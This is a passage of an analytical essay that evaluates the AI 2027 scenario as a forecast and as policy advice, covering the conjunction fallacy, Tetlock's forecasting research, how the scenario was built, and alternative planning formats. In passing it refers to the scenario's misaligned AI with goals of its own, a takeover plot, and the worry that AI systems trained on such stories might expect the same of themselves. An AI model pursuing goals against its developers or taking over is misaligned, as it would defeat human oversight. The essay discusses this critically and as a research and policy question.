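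Marcus also says that if one development comes late, the rest of the timeline moves back. His multiplication therefore estimates the chance that everything happens on schedule, but he uses it to dismiss the chance that the disaster happens within a decade. He thought there was little chance of AI agents that truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, but METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that they were doing so by autumn 2026, less than a year later.

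His complaint about missing probabilities is much better. He thinks serious forecasters would have set out the alternatives and given each a probability, while AI 2027 offers one vivid path and no estimate of how likely the others are. AI 2027 did publish probabilities for some questions, but mainly in the supplements, which most readers never opened. The reviewer for Inference points out that this hides wide uncertainty. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but Lifland's range for one of the skills it needs ran from two weeks to 18 months, and his range for making it cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years.

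The group says it left probabilities out of the text because it would be awkward to write that, with 38% probability, the United States nationalises AGI. That is true, but the site's chart could have shown, beside the progress multiplier, the chance that events would have followed the story up to that point. This figure would have fallen as the multiplier rose.

### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

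Marcus was reminded of an experiment about a woman called Linda, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, but Tversky and Kahneman found that people very often judge the combination more likely when it makes a better story.

Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When students rated the two statements on a scale, 82% of those without statistical training made the mistake, compared with 36% of graduate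 students who had taken several statistics courses. Expertise in the subject didn't prevent it, as doctors who ranked possible symptoms of patients in their own field made the same mistake 91% of the time, on average.

Two further experiments bear more directly on AI 2027 because they were about forecasts. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate the probability of events in the following year. Half of each group judged an outcome alone, and the other half judged the same outcome together with a cause.

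| Who gave the estimates | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| 115 people at a forecasting congress, mostly professional analysts | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |

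The analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work, judged an invasion followed by a break in relations more than three times as likely as a break in relations from any cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that the answer raises their estimate of both happening. If an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a break in relations half the time, the chance of both is 0.5%, but people tend to think of the 50%.

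In AI 2027, an earlier event causes nearly every major event. OpenBrain builds Agent-2, China steals it, the President orders cyberattacks in response, and both countries then move forces around Taiwan. Each added link makes the next event easier to believe but the whole story less probable. The forecasting group warns, in a footnote to its post on scenario scrutiny, that people who have written out a future in detail may overestimate its chances because they can imagine it so easily.

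Some psychologists have objected that people who got the Linda question wrong took "probable" in an everyday sense, closer to "plausible", and weren't making a mathematical mistake. The error is also much less common when researchers ask about frequencies, such as how many women out of 100 would fit each description. This objection is fair for Linda, but it doesn't explain the forecasts, where people chose percentages and saw only one version of the question.

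The finding about frequencies suggests that readers of scenarios could benefit from estimating how often an event would happen instead of asking whether it is plausible. For example, they could imagine 100 worlds like the one in April 2025 and estimate in how many of them China steals a leading model by early 2027. Alexander's remark about the 80th percentile already describes the scenario's speed in this way.

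The two halves of each group gave estimates that can't both be right, but the lower one may be the mistake, so the experiments also don't show that the detailed version misled anyone. Analysts who read only about suspending relations may have given 0.14% because they couldn't think how it would happen. If the invasion reminded the others of a real danger, the detailed version helped them consider a risk the first analysts had missed. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but think that using them as the main way to judge probabilities can be "highly misleading".

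Stories can also make other outcomes seem too unlikely. People tend to underrate an outcome that can come about in many different ways, each improbable, because no single account of it is convincing. If a plan can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance that it fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That is almost four times as likely as the ten-step story in which each step has an 80% chance, but it is much harder to tell as a story. Readers of AI 2027 may therefore give too little weight to the many mundane reasons why superintelligence might come late. Sceptics can make the same mistake about disaster if they reject the scenario's route to it and forget that there may be others.

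### What is known about forecasters

Philip Tetlock, one of the possible judges in Kulveit's bet, spent twenty years measuring how well political experts predict events. According to LeCompte's review of his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts barely beat random guessing. The better ones, whom Tetlock called foxes, were open-minded and self-critical. The worse ones, whom he called hedgehogs, held rigidly to a doctrine and predicted too much change.

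AI 2027 has some of the marks of a hedgehog's forecast. It predicts enormous change, nearly all of it from one idea, that AI will speed up AI research. But the group has behaved more like foxes since then. Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their dates repeatedly, in both directions. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that after a surprise, Tetlock's foxes changed their views about 59% as much as the rules of probability required, and his hedgehogs about 19%.

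Collins also reports that few experts, of either kind, spontaneously allowed for the possibility that their whole picture of the world was wrong. This is a particular danger with a story, since it takes place in a world where its authors' picture is right. A policymaker can correct for it with a simple calculation. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance that the group understands AI progress correctly, in which case superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If the group is wrong, the chance is 5%. The official's own estimate should be

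0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%.

These numbers are invented, but the method is right for anyone impressed by a scenario but unsure whether to believe it. The official would still have a lot to prepare for at 23%.

Writing scenarios and giving probabilities don't have to be separate skills. In forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's team later collected about a million forecasts of some 500 events from thousands of volunteers. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, some volunteers received less than an hour of training a year in probabilistic reasoning, and others received the same amount in developing scenarios. The scenario course covered the forces behind events and the best and worst cases, but also taught people to make their probabilities for all the options add up to 100%. Collins calls this training a rare successful attempt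 to teach people to overcome their biases.

The organisers could measure the improvement because every forecast included a probability. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the result for each possible outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it doesn't. The plot of AI 2027 can't be scored this way because it describes events without giving their probabilities. The group's own grading of the story's pace is informative but doesn't show whether the authors were overconfident.

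### Trust in the story and trust in the models

titotal's complaint about AI 2027 went beyond the flaws in the timelines model. In titotal's view, a gripping story with a complicated model behind it had created a dangerous illusion of certainty. Jasmine Sun, who doubts many of the scenario's predictions, was less bothered. She thinks the disagreement is partly about values, since some people are comfortable with more ideas in circulation, including wrong ones, and others want attention to go only to work that experts have checked.

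The authors' later comments on their process support titotal. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the website, described the timelines supplement as a rough check that the story wasn't crazy, and wondered whether the site would have been better without the supplements. Another commenter in the same online discussion said most people they had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the story hadn't come out of the models.

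Kokotajlo thought this went too far, and he and Lifland tried to reconstruct what had happened. They had written the story and the research side by side for months, and the five supplements affected the story to very different degrees:

- **Timelines:** the date came from Kokotajlo's own median and a crude early version of the method based on benchmarks and gaps. The published model was mostly a check.
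- **Takeoff:** the research determined which milestones the story uses and how much each speeds up research. He wasn't sure how far it had changed the pace.
- **Compute:** the numbers went straight into the story.
- **AI goals:** an early version was the reason the authors gave the misaligned AI the goals it has.
- **Security:** the research confirmed that theft of a model was likely, and helped the authors decide about the cyberattacks.

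Lifland added that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The group had sent the model to everyone who received the later drafts, but he thought almost none of them had looked at it. The year in the title, which did the most to make the scenario famous, therefore rested on the authors' judgement and on a model that few people had reviewed. If the launch page had explained this, readers would have known how much to trust the date.

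Habryka defends the project by saying that its makers tried to make it persuasive only if it was true. People in this debate call a method of persuasion "symmetric" if it works equally well for true and false claims, as using a handsome actor in an advertisement does, and "asymmetric" if it works better for true ones, as publishing data does. Habryka thinks AI 2027 is close to the best of any accessible media in this respect, though he admits that he is biased because he worked on it. His opponent replied that storytelling and a media campaign are symmetric methods, and that being better than most media is a very low bar.

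AI 2027 came with published code, footnotes and bounties, which favor accurate forecasts over false ones because they helped critics find mistakes. The thriller plot, the forecasters' credentials and the year in the title would have been just as persuasive for a false forecast, and the graph on the website did persuade people while it was wrong. Readers who study the supplements benefit from the material that helped critics, but most of the audience met the scenario through a video or a news story, which mainly passed on the plot and the credentials.

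Kokotajlo wrote in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog that the group's first priority is being correct, its second is explaining the ideas engagingly to a wide audience, and reaching particular powerful groups is "maybe third". That helps explain why AI 2027 is poorly suited to officials. An official who wants the main claims, the confidence in each and the reasons for it has to assemble them from 71 pages and five supplements. The group has acknowledged that busy policymakers need a list of ideas they can scan.

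### Could the story help to bring about what it predicts?

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, says AI 2027 makes "scary outcomes seem unavoidable" while hiding its assumptions and the points at which people could still act. Inference quotes her view that this makes the scenario more likely to come true. Her criticism fits the first half of the story better than the second. Until October 2027, almost nobody in the plot makes a choice that changes its direction, but then one close vote determines what follows, and the site shows both results.

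Marcus thinks there are two harms. Stories about imminent AGI are free advertising for AI companies, which want investors to believe it is near, and a plot about conflict between the United States and China strengthens the hawks in both countries. He also says AI 2027 never considers working with China. That is wrong about the slowdown ending, which includes a treaty, but his comments were mainly about the race ending. Plan A, published a year later, is almost entirely about working with China.

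The reviewer for Inference draws a parallel with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued after the first atomic bombs that the United States should threaten war, or even start one, to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, and should then set up a world government. He wanted to prevent a catastrophe that seemed to follow logically from the new weapon. Following his advice could have caused enormous suffering, and the Soviet bomb didn't lead to the war he feared. A convincing story about a decisive weapon can make extreme measures look prudent. In AI 2027, fear of the rival's progress has the same effect on the committee.

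Kokotajlo takes part of this seriously. He told jasmi.news that companies might cite AI 2027 to raise money, or to justify cutting corners because China or a less careful rival would otherwise win, and that the thought keeps him up at night a bit. He answers that companies that want to race will find a justification anyway, so the scenario makes little difference to them, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading. He compared keeping quiet to knowing that a bus is heading for a cliff and not mentioning it in case the driver hits the accelerator.

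These answers are compatible only if the story influences the public much more than it influences companies. That is plausible, because companies already had their own forecasts and their own reasons to hurry, while most of the public had neither. But there is little evidence that AI 2027 changed anyone's behaviour, either toward caution or toward racing. The vice-president read it and went on talking about China much as before. If it had so little effect on officials, it probably hasn't done much to speed up the race either.

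Sun also asked whether AI systems, which learn from text on the internet, might read stories about AI takeovers and learn to expect the same of themselves. Kokotajlo thought companies should remove AI 2027 from their training data, but that any company that needed to do so was already in deep trouble. He compared it to finding raccoons in the machinery of a Moon rocket, where someone should take them out but nobody should then board the rocket. He is right that such a system would be too fragile to trust, but the companies in his own scenario use systems they have good reason to distrust, so the stories may still do harm.

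### Other ways to inform a policymaker

Policymakers can get advice about uncertain futures in several other forms, and most of them supply something that a single story lacks.

| Format | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One detailed story | A chain of causes with dates, which a newcomer can follow | The odds, and the other paths |
| A set of contrasting scenarios | Several futures in which to try out the same policy | Usually the odds |
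| A war game | Practice at deciding under pressure, and some surprises about how rivals react | Any test of what the organisers have assumed |
| A forecasting panel | A probability for each question | The connections between events |
| A review of the evidence | What researchers know, and where they disagree | What might happen next, and in what order |

Sets of scenarios are the closest alternative, and companies such as Shell have long used them. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends them for AI because neither experts nor forecasting methods can reliably predict it, which means a strategy needs to work in several plausible futures. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, presents five scenarios built from six major uncertainties. They leave out any action by the British government, so officials can add a policy to each one and see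 what changes.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has explained how it developed its set of scenarios. It began with 25 factors that could affect major decisions about AI, such as whether alignment methods work at high levels of ability and whether one developer has a clear lead. It cut these to nine that were as independent as possible and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, which range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion.

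This procedure makes it harder to overlook a future just because it makes a dull story, but choosing which futures to keep still takes judgement. CFG left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did this because it thought futures with misuse mattered more to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because the omitted futures were unlikely. That is a reasonable choice for planning, but anyone who counts the scenarios to estimate the danger will get a misleading answer.

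Yes-or-no questions also leave out the order of events. The plot of AI 2027 depends on whether China steals Agent-2 before or after American companies improve their security, and on whether OpenBrain's leaders learn about Agent-4 before they depend on it. CFG restores the order by writing a year-by-year story with several endings for each scenario, so its set is partly a collection of stories like AI 2027. CFG also used Kokotajlo's 2021 post to help decide which factors to track, and had informal contact with the AI 2027 team.

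War games have the same limit as the group's tabletop exercise, but they are better than stories at showing how a plan survives an opponent, because another person plays the opponent, whereas a story's author controls both sides. The AI Futures Project makes this comparison itself, arguing that a general should say which army will take which beach and how it will meet the counterattack, not just that everyone will land and drive inland.

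Panels provide the numbers that Marcus found missing, though sometimes from only a few people's answers. About 20 technical specialists, policy experts and professional forecasters took part in a workshop on AI risk and policy run by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI safety nonprofit FLI. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warned that the results were not fully authoritative. A median of so few forecasts is easy to quote but may be no more reliable than the guesses in a story.

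Reviews of the evidence are the most cautious format. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio prepares for governments. CFG used it as a source on the risks of future models. Officials can learn from it what tests have found and what researchers dispute, but it can't replace a scenario for someone who wants to know how several of these risks might interact in the same month.

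An official could combine these formats. The group learned from writing its story that a pause would need equipment for checking chips. A panel could estimate how likely engineers are to have that equipment ready within two years, and a war game could show how quickly a rival might find a way around it. The official could then check whether the equipment would still be worth the money in each of CFG's five futures, including the one in which AI progress stalls.
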